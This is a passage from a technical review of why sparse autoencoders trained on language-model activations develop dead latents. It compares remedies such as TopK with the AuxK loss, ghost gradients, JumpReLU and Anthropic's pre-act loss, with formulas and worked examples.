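The best-supported explanation is that whether an SAE has a latent for a concept depends on how often the concept appears in its training data. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), estimated how often each one appears in the training data, and checked whether the SAEs had a latent for it. Common concepts almost always had one and rare ones did not. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest SAE, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens.

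This relation also gives an estimate of how much the cut-off itself could contribute. If a latent represents a concept at that frequency and fires once per mention, it has about a 43% chance in the largest SAE of staying silent for 10 million tokens and counting as dead. The chance is about 2.5% in the SAE with 4 million latents and negligible in the smallest. So the cut-off may account for part of the 65% of latents that were dead in the largest SAE, but for almost none of the 35% in the SAE with 4 million.

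Templeton and colleagues conclude from the same finding that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the training data it needs grows in proportion to the number of latents it is meant to learn. They do not apply this to dead latents, but the reasoning extends to them easily. If the concept a latent could represent rarely appears in the data, the latent spends most of its training on other inputs, where the penalty pushes its activation down.

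Anthropic's method of choosing the length of a run makes a shortage of data per latent more likely in large SAEs. For its largest SAE, Anthropic chose the number of training steps that should give the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. In its tests, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster with the budget than the best number of steps, so at a constant batch size each latent gets less data as the budget grows. A default April run with 131,072 latents has 6,250 activation vectors per latent, and keeping that ratio with 34 million latents would take about 210 billion vectors.

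Across these three SAEs, the loss fell with size but the share of dead latents rose. Templeton and colleagues had used the loss as their guide partly because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have fewer dead or otherwise degenerate latents. They also chose the learning rate with the lowest loss from a narrow range, so they could have chosen a rate that killed more latents if the surviving ones reconstructed better.

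### An initialisation that overshoots

Anthropic had described another possible cause in April, without linking it to dead latents. It noticed that the reconstruction loss at the start of training rises with the number of latents $m$, and warned that this might cause problems once $m$ is large enough.

The reason follows from the transpose. Suppose that all decoder vectors start with length $\rho$ in random directions and that the encoder is their transpose. On any given input about half of the latents fire, and their outputs add up to approximately

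$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{m\,\rho^2}{2n}\,x$$

At Anthropic's suggested length of 0.1, the first reconstruction is about as long as the input when the SAE has 200 times as many latents as the input has entries. For $n = 512$, that is about 100,000 latents. With 1 million latents, the reconstruction would be ten times too long and the squared error about 85 times the squared length of the input. The residual would then point away from the input, and the first updates would push down every latent that fires, even with the penalty at zero. At that size, the transpose loses the advantage it has in a smaller SAE.

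Anthropic set the starting length based on $n$ and $m$. It called its method unprincipled, but the method should have avoided the worst of the overshooting. Halving $\rho$ makes the first reconstruction four times shorter. Outsiders cannot calculate how close the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs came to overshooting, because Anthropic does not disclose the model's size.

In January 2025, Anthropic described a newer setup. For SAEs that reconstruct their own input, the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose multiplied by $n/m$. This cancels $m$ in the formula above, so with zero biases the first reconstruction would no longer grow with dictionary size. Anthropic instead set each bias from a sample of the data so that about 10,000 latents in total fire on an input, and said it considered this step important for avoiding dead latents.

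## June 2024: TopK autoencoders and the auxiliary loss for dead latents

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million latents, of which 7% were dead. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that 65% of the latents in its largest SAE were dead. Gao's team had made two changes relevant to dead latents. They replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, which lets only a fixed number of latents fire on each input, and added AuxK, an extra loss that trains latents after they have died. AuxK closely resembles ghost gradients, which Anthropic had withdrawn three months earlier.

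### Keeping only the k largest

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the rule and tested it on images of handwritten digits and toys. In the version that Gao and colleagues used, the SAE computes every latent's pre-activation as before, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero:

$$z = W_e\,(x - b_d) + b_e, \qquad f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

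The decoder stays the same, and the training loss is the squared error alone:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

TopK needs no L1 penalty because the rule fixes L0. With $k = 32$, 32 latents fire on every input, so there is no need to search for the $\lambda$ that gives that number. Dropping the penalty also removes the shrinkage it caused. In the example from the first section, the penalty held latent B's activation below its best value of 1, and without the penalty it settles at 1. Gao and colleagues checked this on trained SAEs by fixing which latents fired on each input and then searching for the activations that gave the lowest error. In ReLU SAEs, the best activations were larger on average than the SAE's own. In TopK SAEs, they were not systematically larger.

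Two other parts of the 2023 design become optional. Without an L1 penalty, an SAE can't lower its loss by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors, so the decoder vectors no longer need a fixed length. Gao and colleagues kept the fixed length because it improved reconstruction. Removing the encoder bias $b_e$ did not change the final error and only slightly slowed convergence.

The main drawback of TopK is that every token gets the same number of latents, however much information it contains. Gao and colleagues conceded that this is probably not ideal and would have preferred to fix the average number per token.

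### Why latents still die

The L1 penalty was the best-known cause of dead latents, so a design without one might seem to solve the problem. The gradients show why it doesn't. Write $S$ for the set of $k$ latents that fire on an input and $r$ for the residual. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} -2\,r\cdot d_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,f_i\,r$$

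TopK autoencoders drop the $\lambda$ penalty, which pushed down every latent that fired. But a latent still gets no gradient from an input where it falls outside the top $k$, so a latent that never ranks in the top $k$ gets no gradient at all.

Under TopK, a latent can die without any change to its own weights. A ReLU latent fires when its pre-activation is above zero, but a TopK latent fires only when its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest, and that threshold moves as the other latents train. Latents that fire learn to match their inputs better, which tends to raise their pre-activations and therefore the threshold. Makhzani and Frey described this effect in 2013, writing that at low $k$, training assigns hidden units to groups of examples in the first few passes through the data and then keeps reinforcing the same units, while others get no gradient and stay "dead".

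Their remedy was to start with a large $k$ and lower it, so that all hidden units had a good chance of training. For a target of 15, they started at 100, lowered $k$ linearly over the first half of the run and held it at 15 for the second half. Anthropic's penalty warm-up of April 2024 uses the same idea, starting with many active latents and tightening the constraint later.

The problem is much larger in SAEs for language models, because each input trains a tiny share of the dictionary, about one latent in 65,000 with 2 million latents and $k = 32$. A batch of 131,072 tokens, the size Gao and colleagues used for most of their experiments, has about 4.2 million places in the top 32, or an average of two per latent. If a tenth of the latents fill all of those places, the rest learn nothing.

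### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues define AuxK as an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

1. Flag a latent as dead if it has not fired for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million. At a batch size of 131,072, that is about 76 training steps.
2. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual $r = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Among the dead latents, pick the $k_{aux}$ with the largest pre-activations on this input, typically 512. Call this set $A$.
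4. Add up their decoder vectors, weighted by their pre-activations, to get a prediction of the residual. The decoder's bias is left out of the sum:

$$\hat{r} = \sum_{i \in A} z_i\, d_i$$

5. Add the squared error of this prediction to the loss, with a small coefficient $\alpha$, typically $1/32$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\lVert r - \hat{r}\rVert_2^2$$

They chose $k_{aux}$ as a power of two close to half the number of entries in the activation vector, which gave 512 for GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries. Training was not very sensitive to either setting. They also normalised the auxiliary loss separately for each token, because the size of the error changes during training. In large runs, the auxiliary loss was very occasionally NaN, and they set it to zero in those cases so that the run would not collapse.

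Ghost gradients needed an exponential activation because a dead ReLU latent has only negative pre-activations. AuxK doesn't need one because a dead TopK latent may have a positive pre-activation on half the data and still never reach the top 32. Its pre-activation can go into the second pass unchanged.

AuxK may still fail to revive dead latents whose pre-activations are negative on every input. Gao and colleagues apply a ReLU after TopK in the main pass, where it made no visible difference because the $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive. They do not specify whether they also apply it in the auxiliary pass. If they do, AuxK gives no gradient to latents with only negative pre-activations, and later work on models where AuxK fails found many such latents.

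### One input, worked through

In the earlier two-neuron example, with centred input $\bar{x} = (2, 1)$, let $k = 1$ and $k_{aux} = 1$. Suppose latent B's encoder bias has dropped to −0.9, and B and C have both been inactive long enough to count as dead.

| Latent | Vector | Encoder bias | Pre-activation | Role on this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | fires |
| B | (0, 1) | −0.9 | 0.1 | strongest dead latent, used by AuxK |
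| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.5 | −0.9 | no gradient |

A alone reconstructs (1.5, 0) of the centred input, so the residual is (0.5, 1) and the main loss is 1.25. B's prediction of the residual is 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.1), which leaves an error of (0.5, 0.9) with a squared length of 1.06. Ignoring the normalisation, the auxiliary term adds 1.06 × 1/32 = 0.033 to the loss.

The gradient on B's pre-activation is $-2\alpha\,(r-\hat{r})\cdot d_B$, or about −0.056, so gradient descent raises the pre-activation. If only B's bias changes, the pre-activation rises until it reaches 1, the residual's component along B's decoder vector. The AuxK gradient on B's pre-activation is then zero, and A still ranks first on this input with a pre-activation of 1.5.

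B revives on a different input, $\bar{x} = (0.8, 1)$. At first A's pre-activation is 0.3 and B's is 0.1, so A fires and the loss is again 1.25. Once B's bias has risen by more than 0.2, B ranks first and fires instead of A. When the bias reaches zero, B fires at 1 and the loss is 0.64.

AuxK trains a dead latent to predict the residual, not to enter the top $k$. The latent fires on an input if its activation there exceeds the smallest activation in the top $k$. This condition is sensible because a latent that meets it should usually improve the reconstruction. But AuxK can leave a latent dead even after it has learned a real pattern, if its activations are always too small to reach the top $k$.

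The auxiliary pass selects 512 dead latents per token, which helps explain how it can revive a large number of them. If 90% of 2 million latents are dead, each dead latent is selected about 36 times per batch on average, compared with two times per latent in the main pass. The same few dead latents could still receive most of the selections, but once a latent starts to fire, it is no longer flagged as dead and the next-ranked dead latent is selected instead.

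### How AuxK differs from ghost gradients

Both methods run the dead latents a second time and train them to predict the residual. Most of the other details changed.

| | Ghost gradients, January 2024 | AuxK, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of SAE | ReLU with an L1 penalty | TopK |
| Tokens without firing before a latent counts as dead | 2 million | typically 10 million |
| Activation function in the second pass | exponential | the pre-activation itself |
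| Dead latents that take part | all of them, on every input | the 512 or so with the largest pre-activations on that input |
| Scaling of the dead latents' output | to half the length of the residual | none |
| Weight of the extra loss | rescaled to equal the main reconstruction loss | fixed coefficient, typically 1/32 |
| Extra computation | roughly 100% by Anthropic's estimate | about 10% |

The difference in computation comes mostly from the third and fourth rows. Encoding takes most of the computation in a TopK SAE because it multiplies the input by every encoder vector. AuxK reuses the resulting pre-activations and decodes only 512 more latents. Ghost gradients use an exponential that gives every dead latent a positive activation, so they must decode all of the dead latents, which could mean millions. AuxK adds 10% to the computation, which it offsets once about 9% of the latents would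 otherwise die, whereas ghost gradients double the computation and offset it only if half would otherwise die.

Dropping the scaling step changes how easily a dead latent can recover. Under ghost gradients, a lone dead latent's pre-activation rises only on inputs where the cosine between its decoder vector and the residual is above one half. Under AuxK, it rises wherever the residual's component along the decoder vector exceeds the latent's pre-activation, so a slight overlap is enough for a latent whose pre-activation is just above zero. Without the scaling, the gradients also no longer grow as the number of dead latents falls, which Rajamanoharan at Google DeepMind had found odd and corrected by hand.

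Gao and colleagues call AuxK "similar to" ghost gradients, and Anthropic called it a variant of them in its June 2024 update. Anthropic dropped the original January procedure, and AuxK does not use that procedure's exponential, half-length target or matched loss. But the underlying idea, a second loss that trains dead latents on the residual at every step, returned within three months at another company. Tom Conerly of Anthropic had written in February that he expected better versions to exist, and AuxK is a good candidate for one.

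Anthropic had stopped seeing a benefit from ghost gradients when its recipe left fewer than 1% of latents dead, whereas OpenAI's TopK SAEs could lose nearly all of their latents without countermeasures. AuxK's success in that setting makes it more likely that ghost gradients became redundant at Anthropic than that the idea behind them was wrong. This evidence is indirect because Gao and colleagues describe no run that used the original ghost gradients on a TopK SAE.

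### What OpenAI measured

In their main test of dead-latent treatments, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 2 million latents and $k = 32$ on GPT-2 small. They trained them with and without AuxK, and with and without initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which Anthropic had independently adopted in April. With neither treatment, up to 90% of latents were dead. With either or both, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the reduction mostly to the combination of the two.

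The 90% count is not an artefact of the cut-off. An average latent in this SAE would fire about 150 times in 10 million tokens, so one that does not fire at all is either dead or fires extremely rarely. The early spike is also expected, because AuxK can't act on a latent until it has not fired for 10 million tokens.

It is harder to tell how much each treatment does alone, because Gao and colleagues plot the separate runs as curves and give no figures in the text, though they write that AuxK eliminates almost all dead latents by the end of training. This ablation also covers only one language model, one dictionary size and one value of $k$. In a separate ablation with 131,072 latents, initializing the encoder to the transpose of the decoder substantially lowered the reconstruction error.

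The transposed start probably helps here for the same reason as in a ReLU SAE: the first updates raise the pre-activations of the latents that fire. If the encoder and decoder directions were independent, the first updates would lower about half of these pre-activations, which could push those latents out of the top $k$. The overshoot that Anthropic had warned about is less of a risk with TopK, because only $k$ latents fire at the start instead of about half the dictionary. Gao and colleagues scaled the encoder so that the first reconstructions had the same norm as the inputs, and found that this made no difference when they used the transposed start.

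Gao and colleagues' comparison with older designs is less favorable to AuxK, because their ReLU baselines generally had few dead latents, a share similar to or lower than in the TopK SAEs. The GPT-2 small baselines had an L1 penalty, four rounds of resampling and about 51 billion tokens of training, over six times as many as Bricken and colleagues had used. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues replaced resampling with the penalty warm-up from Anthropic's April recipe. TopK's better reconstruction at a given sparsity in these experiments therefore did not come from keeping more latents alive.

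Gao and colleagues don't describe a TopK SAE trained with resampling instead of AuxK, so their results don't show which works better. But AuxK has a practical advantage because it works continuously and avoids the jumps in the loss that follow resampling.

### Dictionary size and the GPT-4 autoencoder

Gao and colleagues confirm Anthropic's finding that larger dictionaries have a higher share of dead latents. They offer their largest SAE, trained on GPT-4 residual stream activations from 40 billion tokens, as evidence that AuxK and initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder can limit this growth.

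| | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16 million | 34 million |
| Dead share | 7% | 65% |
| Live latents | about 15 million | about 12 million |
| Treatment of dead latents | AuxK and transposed start | transposed start |

Both companies counted a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activating, which makes the figures more comparable than most. OpenAI's SAE had half as many latents but more live ones. The SAEs also differed in language model, activation function, sparsity and training budget, and OpenAI did not train a GPT-4 SAE of this size without AuxK. The 7% figure therefore shows that a very large SAE can keep most of its latents alive, but not how many of them would have died without AuxK.

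The SAE also had not finished training. Gao and colleagues distinguish between training for the lowest error at a fixed compute budget and training until the error stops falling, and they lacked the compute for the second at 16 million latents. The best learning rate for a fixed budget was about four times higher than for training until the error stops falling. Anecdotally, they found that lower learning rates reduced the number of dead latents, even when they lowered the rate of an SAE already trained for a fixed budget. Anthropic had trained its largest SAE for a fixed budget, which may be part of why so many of its latents died.

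AuxK also does not remove the constraint of limited training data per latent. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the error to stop falling grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. On that trend, going from 131,072 latents to 16 million multiplies the number of latents by 128 but the number of tokens by only about 23, so the average latent fires on about a fifth as many tokens during training. Gao and colleagues note that this can't continue indefinitely, since each latent would eventually get almost no gradient.

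*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) describes TopK SAEs for a weather-forecasting model, trained with an AuxK-type loss and a dead-latent cut-off of 5 million inputs. The SAEs took much longer to clear their dead latents when $k$ was low, especially with large dictionaries, and some of the sparsest SAEs never cleared all of them. In the sparser SAEs, a larger dictionary had no measurable effect on the reconstruction error, possibly because the added latents stayed dead.

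Having few dead latents does not guarantee that the live ones are useful, but there is some evidence that AuxK does not merely move latents into the ultralow density cluster. Gao and colleagues plotted how often latents fired and found one broad peak, without the separate group of very rare latents that Bricken and colleagues had seen. They note that AuxK should have this effect because it treats any latent that fires less than about once in 10 million tokens as dead and keeps training it. Their count covered only 15 million tokens, in which a latent near that threshold would fire once or twice, so it is a rough check on the rarest latents.

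For many of the GPT-4 SAE's latents, randomly sampled activations did not yet fit a single clear meaning. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions lowered GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with about 10% as much compute. Gao and colleagues listed better auxiliary losses for dead latents among the improvements they wanted.

### Anthropic's replication without AuxK

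The same month, Anthropic compared TopK SAEs with its standard SAEs, which used ReLU and an L1 penalty, and with Google DeepMind's Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. Anthropic initialized the TopK and Gated SAEs with transposed weights. It did not implement AuxK, and gave this omission as an example of how much less tuning the TopK SAEs had received than the standard ones.

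Even so, TopK and Gated SAEs both reconstructed the activations significantly better than standard SAEs at the same sparsity, and did about as well as each other. Anthropic's researchers then scored 100 latents by hand for how consistent and how complex their patterns were, without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no discernible difference between the designs. An automated test on 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs gave a similar result.

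Part of the gain that Gao and colleagues reported does not depend on AuxK, because replacing the L1 penalty was enough to improve reconstruction, at least at the sizes Anthropic tried. The only dictionary size Anthropic mentions is 256,000 latents, about an eighth of the size at which Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of latents dead.

For dead latents, the replication shows very little, because Anthropic did not report how many there were. It did count the latents that fire often:

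| SAE | Average L0 | Latents firing on more than 1 in 100 tokens | Latents firing on more than 1 in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

If these SAEs also had 256,000 latents, even the 8,076 in the top row are only about 3% of the dictionary. The rest could be rare and useful, or dead, and the table doesn't show which. The interpretability scores don't help either, since a latent that never fires has no examples to score.

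A TopK SAE with many dead latents could therefore have produced all of Anthropic's results. Its live latents could still be as interpretable as a standard SAE's, and it could still reconstruct better because the L1 penalty shrinks the standard SAE's activations. If many latents did die, the comparison understates how well TopK can perform when dead latents are treated. Anthropic could have settled this by training the same SAEs with AuxK and publishing the share of dead latents with and without it.

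## Mid-2024 to 2025: JumpReLU, a penalty on silent latents, and what training libraries kept

The Gated SAEs in Anthropic's June 2024 comparison came from Google DeepMind, which had kept resampling as its default treatment for dead latents. By July, it was training SAEs with a new activation rule, JumpReLU, and reported few dead latents without resampling or an auxiliary loss. Anthropic adopted JumpReLU too, but in January 2025 it added a small penalty on latents that do not fire.

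### Gated autoencoders still needed resampling

A Gated SAE computes two pre-activations for each latent. The gate determines whether the latent fires, and the magnitude determines how strongly:

$$f_i = \mathbf{1}[\pi_{gate,i} > 0]\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{mag,i})$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{gate,i}) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{frozen}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{gate}))\rVert_2^2$$

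The last term is an auxiliary loss that trains the gate to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder, because the on-off step passes no gradient to the gate. This loss isn't meant to address dead latents. A latent whose gate is closed on every input contributes zero to all three terms and gets no gradient from any of them.

In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues resampled dead latents, mostly following the 2023 procedure. After each reset they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value and raised it back over 1,000 steps. Resampling still increased both L0 and loss recovered, which made it hard to compare settings.

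It also worked very unevenly. They trained Gated SAEs with 131,072 latents on Google's Gemma-7B and counted how many latents fired in a sample of over a million held-out tokens. For the MLP output of layer 20, at least 99.9% of latents were alive in every run but one, while for the MLP output of layer 27, 3.5% to 6.1% were. They called latent death unpredictable and saw few patterns in it.

Their ReLU baselines show one pattern, the opposite of what you would expect from the L1 penalty's reputation. These SAEs had 196,608 latents, and the runs below all use the residual stream of Gemma-7B and a learning rate of 0.00075.

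| L1 coefficient $\lambda$ | Alive, layer 13 | Alive, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00009 | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.00005 | 25.8% | no run listed |
| 0.00004 | no run listed | 99.9% |
| 0.00003 | 8.6% | 35.6% |
| 0.00002 | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| 0.00001 | 4.6% | 12.3% |

Weaker penalties left far fewer latents alive. The listed runs are a selection, so the pattern may be less consistent than it looks. It fits Rajamanoharan's earlier conjecture that, with almost no penalty, about 1,000 constantly firing latents can do nearly all the reconstruction.

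A larger dictionary could also end up with fewer working latents. On the residual stream of layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B, baselines with 196,608 latents had 1% to 10% of them alive (roughly 2,000 to 19,500), while baselines with 49,152 latents had 37% to 68% alive (18,000 to 33,600), though the penalties differed somewhat between the two groups. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had switched to smaller dictionaries at these sites because so many latents died in early runs.

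### JumpReLU without resampling

In July 2024, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$ and penalised L0 directly:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f\rVert_0$$

The threshold has no ordinary gradient, because moving it slightly usually changes nothing. They therefore use a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope within a narrow window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold. With $r$ for the residual, the gradient on the threshold is

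$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i} \approx \begin{cases}\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,(2\theta_i\, r\cdot d_i - \lambda) & \text{if } |z_i-\theta_i| < \varepsilon/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Gradient descent lowers the threshold when firing would reduce the error by more than the price $\lambda$, and raises it otherwise.

A JumpReLU latent can die in the same way as a ReLU latent. Its threshold learns only from inputs whose pre-activations fall within the window, so if every pre-activation is below the window, the latent gets no gradient. But unlike an L1 penalty, the L0 penalty acts only on the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder learn only to reconstruct. This probably helps keep JumpReLU latents alive, though Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not test that explanation.

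"Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders" plots the share of dead latents in SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on three layers of Gemma 2 9B for 8 billion tokens each. JumpReLU SAEs consistently had few dead latents, as did TopK SAEs trained with AuxK, but the text gives no percentages. The paper counts a latent as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in 10 million. The firing statistics covered about 10.2 million tokens, so a latent that fired at most once would count as dead.

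The original Gated SAE, the only design in this comparison that used resampling, had around 40% dead latents at layer 20. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resampling, because nobody trained the same Gated SAE without it. When Rajamanoharan's team replaced the Gated SAE's L1 penalty with the one from Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, they no longer needed resampling. They also let the auxiliary term train the decoder and initialized the decoder vectors at length 0.1, so the new penalty may not be the only reason.

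The JumpReLU SAEs were also trained with precautions. Their encoders were initialized as the transpose of their decoders, the penalty rose from zero over the first 10,000 steps, and the learning rate was also warmed up. The experiments don't show how many latents would die without these measures.

JumpReLU SAEs in other work have had many silent latents. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports the share of latents that fired on an evaluation set for JumpReLU SAEs of three sizes at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

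| Latents | Alive at L0 of 19 | Live latents | Alive at L0 of about 640 | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 62.2% | about 2,550 | 25.6% | about 1,050 |
| 16,384 | 40.9% | about 6,700 | 7.0% | about 1,150 |
| 65,536 | 22.0% | about 14,400 | 1.7% | about 1,100 |

The size of the evaluation set may partly explain the figures for sparse SAEs, but those for dense SAEs are harder to explain that way. Making the dictionary 16 times larger added almost no working latents, and the total stayed close to the 1,000 that Rajamanoharan had guessed.

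### Anthropic's January 2025 recipe

*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a 2025 post by a SAELens user, reports that Google DeepMind's version needed about 2 billion training tokens and that L0 barely moved for the first billion. The user found Anthropic's version much easier to train, but the post gives no figures on dead latents.

Anthropic's SAE stores the logarithm of each threshold, $t_i$, so that the threshold $e^{t_i}$ is always positive:

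$$z = W_e x + b_e, \qquad f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > e^{t_i} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_S\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,f_i\lVert d_i\rVert_2\big) + \mathcal{L}_P$$

The constant $c$ is 4, and the suggested $\lambda_S$ is 20. The last term, $\mathcal{L}_P$, is the pre-act loss. Tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1, so the tanh penalty approximates a count of the active latents. Unlike Google DeepMind's L0 penalty, it also gives the encoder a gradient that lowers the activations of firing latents. The table compares this gradient with the one from the April recipe for different values of $f_i\lVert d_i\rVert$, the length of what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Both columns omit a common factor of $\lVert d_i\rVert$.

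| Length of contribution | April 2024, $\lambda = 5$ | January 2025, $\lambda_S = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 68 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 |

The penalty barely affects strong latents but is much harsher on weak ones than before. A latent that has not yet learned a clear pattern is at risk of dying once $\lambda_S$ is high. Anthropic raises $\lambda_S$ linearly from zero over the whole run, rather than over the first 5% of steps as in the April recipe, so latents have much longer to learn.

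### A starting bias measured from the data

To make about 10,000 latents fire on each input, Anthropic sets each latent's starting bias so that the latent fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of inputs, where $m$ is the number of latents. An implementer can run a sample of the data through the encoder, find the value $q_i$ that $w_i \cdot x$ exceeds on that fraction of inputs, and set the bias to $e^{t_i} - q_i$.

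| Latents | Share of inputs on which each fires | Inputs per batch of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 7.6% | 2,500 |
| 1 million | 1% | 328 |
| 34 million | 0.03% | about 10 |

Every latent therefore gets a gradient from the first batch, even in a very large SAE. Under the April recipe's zero biases, a large average activation could keep some latents silent from the start. Measuring $q_i$ on real data also corrects for this. Anthropic doesn't compare results with and without this step. The rule doesn't work for SAEs with fewer than 10,000 latents, because it would require each latent to fire on more than 100% of inputs.

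The recipe's straight-through window is also wide, with $\varepsilon = 2$. Google DeepMind used 0.001 on activations scaled to a length of about 1, whereas Anthropic scales them to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$. For activations with 4,096 entries, Google DeepMind's window is about 0.06 on Anthropic's scale, roughly 30 times narrower than Anthropic's. A wider window lets more silent latents adjust their thresholds.

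Anthropic starts $t$ at 0.1. Because $t$ is the logarithm of the threshold, the threshold starts at about 1.1 and the window runs from 0.1 to 2.1. Someone who mistakenly sets the threshold itself to 0.1 gets a window from −0.9 to 1.1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that negative pre-activations can bias the gradient when the window reaches below zero.

### The pre-act loss, as printed and as probably intended

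Anthropic describes the pre-act loss as a small penalty on latents that don't fire, and found it "extremely helpful" in reducing dead latents. It gives no figures, and it had not extensively ablated the recipe. The printed formula is

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{t_i} - f_i\big)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2, \qquad \lambda_P = 3\times10^{-6}$$

When a latent fires, $f_i$ is above the threshold and its term is zero. When it is silent, $f_i$ is zero and the term is $\lambda_P e^{t_i}\lVert d_i\rVert$, however far the pre-activation is below the threshold. This term contains neither the encoder vector nor the bias, so it gives them no gradient. It can only lower the threshold and shorten the decoder vector. Lowering the threshold can revive a latent whose pre-activation is sometimes positive, but not one whose pre-activation is always negative, because the threshold is always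 above zero.

Anthropic also says it lets gradient flow through the straight-through estimator to all parameters, but its published derivative for the pre-activation is zero below the threshold. If the code gives the pre-activation a slope inside the estimator's window, gradient from the published loss also reaches the encoders of latents whose pre-activations are within 1 of their thresholds. Latents further below their thresholds would still get no encoder gradient.

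The loss does what its name suggests if the pre-activation replaces the activation:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{t_i} - z_i\big)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2$$

Each silent latent now gets a gradient of $-\lambda_P\lVert d_i\rVert$ on its pre-activation, so gradient descent raises it. Implementers should use this form. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a related kind of network, with up to 30 million latents, that predicts the outputs of a model's MLP layers instead of reconstructing its own input. The paper's main text doesn't settle which form is right, because it gives the loss as squared error plus the tanh penalty, without a pre-act term, and leaves the training details to an appendix.

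Latent C from the earlier example had a pre-activation of −0.9 and a decoder vector of length 1. Suppose its threshold is 0.5. The printed formula gives a loss of $0.5\lambda_P$ and no gradient on C's encoder, while the corrected formula gives a loss of $1.4\lambda_P$ and pushes C's bias up until the pre-activation reaches the threshold.

Moving the bias alone that far would take over 2 billion steps with plain gradient descent at Anthropic's default learning rate of 0.0002. With Adam, it would take about 7,000 steps for a latent that has been dead from the start, and changes to the encoder vector should reduce that number.

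The coefficient is tiny because the loss acts on nearly every input. If a latent fires on one input in 100,000, the pre-act loss gives it about the same gradient, averaged over a batch, as an ordinary gradient of 0.3 on the single input where it fires. For a latent that fires once in 10 million inputs, the equivalent is 30. The loss therefore has a relatively stronger effect on rarer latents, including those in the ultralow density cluster, which resampling and AuxK can miss. It needs no cut-off for when a latent counts as dead, and no second pass through the decoder.

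The pre-act loss has a weakness: unlike ghost gradients and AuxK, it contains no information about what the SAE fails to reconstruct. It moves the encoder vector towards the average of the inputs on which the latent is silent, which for a dead latent is the average of all inputs. The latent has to start firing before the main loss can give it something useful to represent.

The factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$ can also hinder revival, because gradient descent can lower the loss by shortening the decoder vector, and nothing opposes this in a dead latent. With 4,096 entries per vector, each decoder entry starts at 0.016 or less. Adam can move it by about 0.0002 per step, so the vector of a latent that was dead from the start could shrink almost to zero within 80 steps. Treating the length as a constant in the backward pass would prevent this, although Anthropic doesn't mention doing so.

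### What the open libraries kept

Open-source tools adopted ghost gradients quickly and kept them after their withdrawal in March 2024. Joseph Bloom, who created SAELens, had already used his faulty version for *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. SAELens later added the April 2024 recipe, with its penalty schedule and gradient clipping, in a change that still adjusted the ghost-gradient code.

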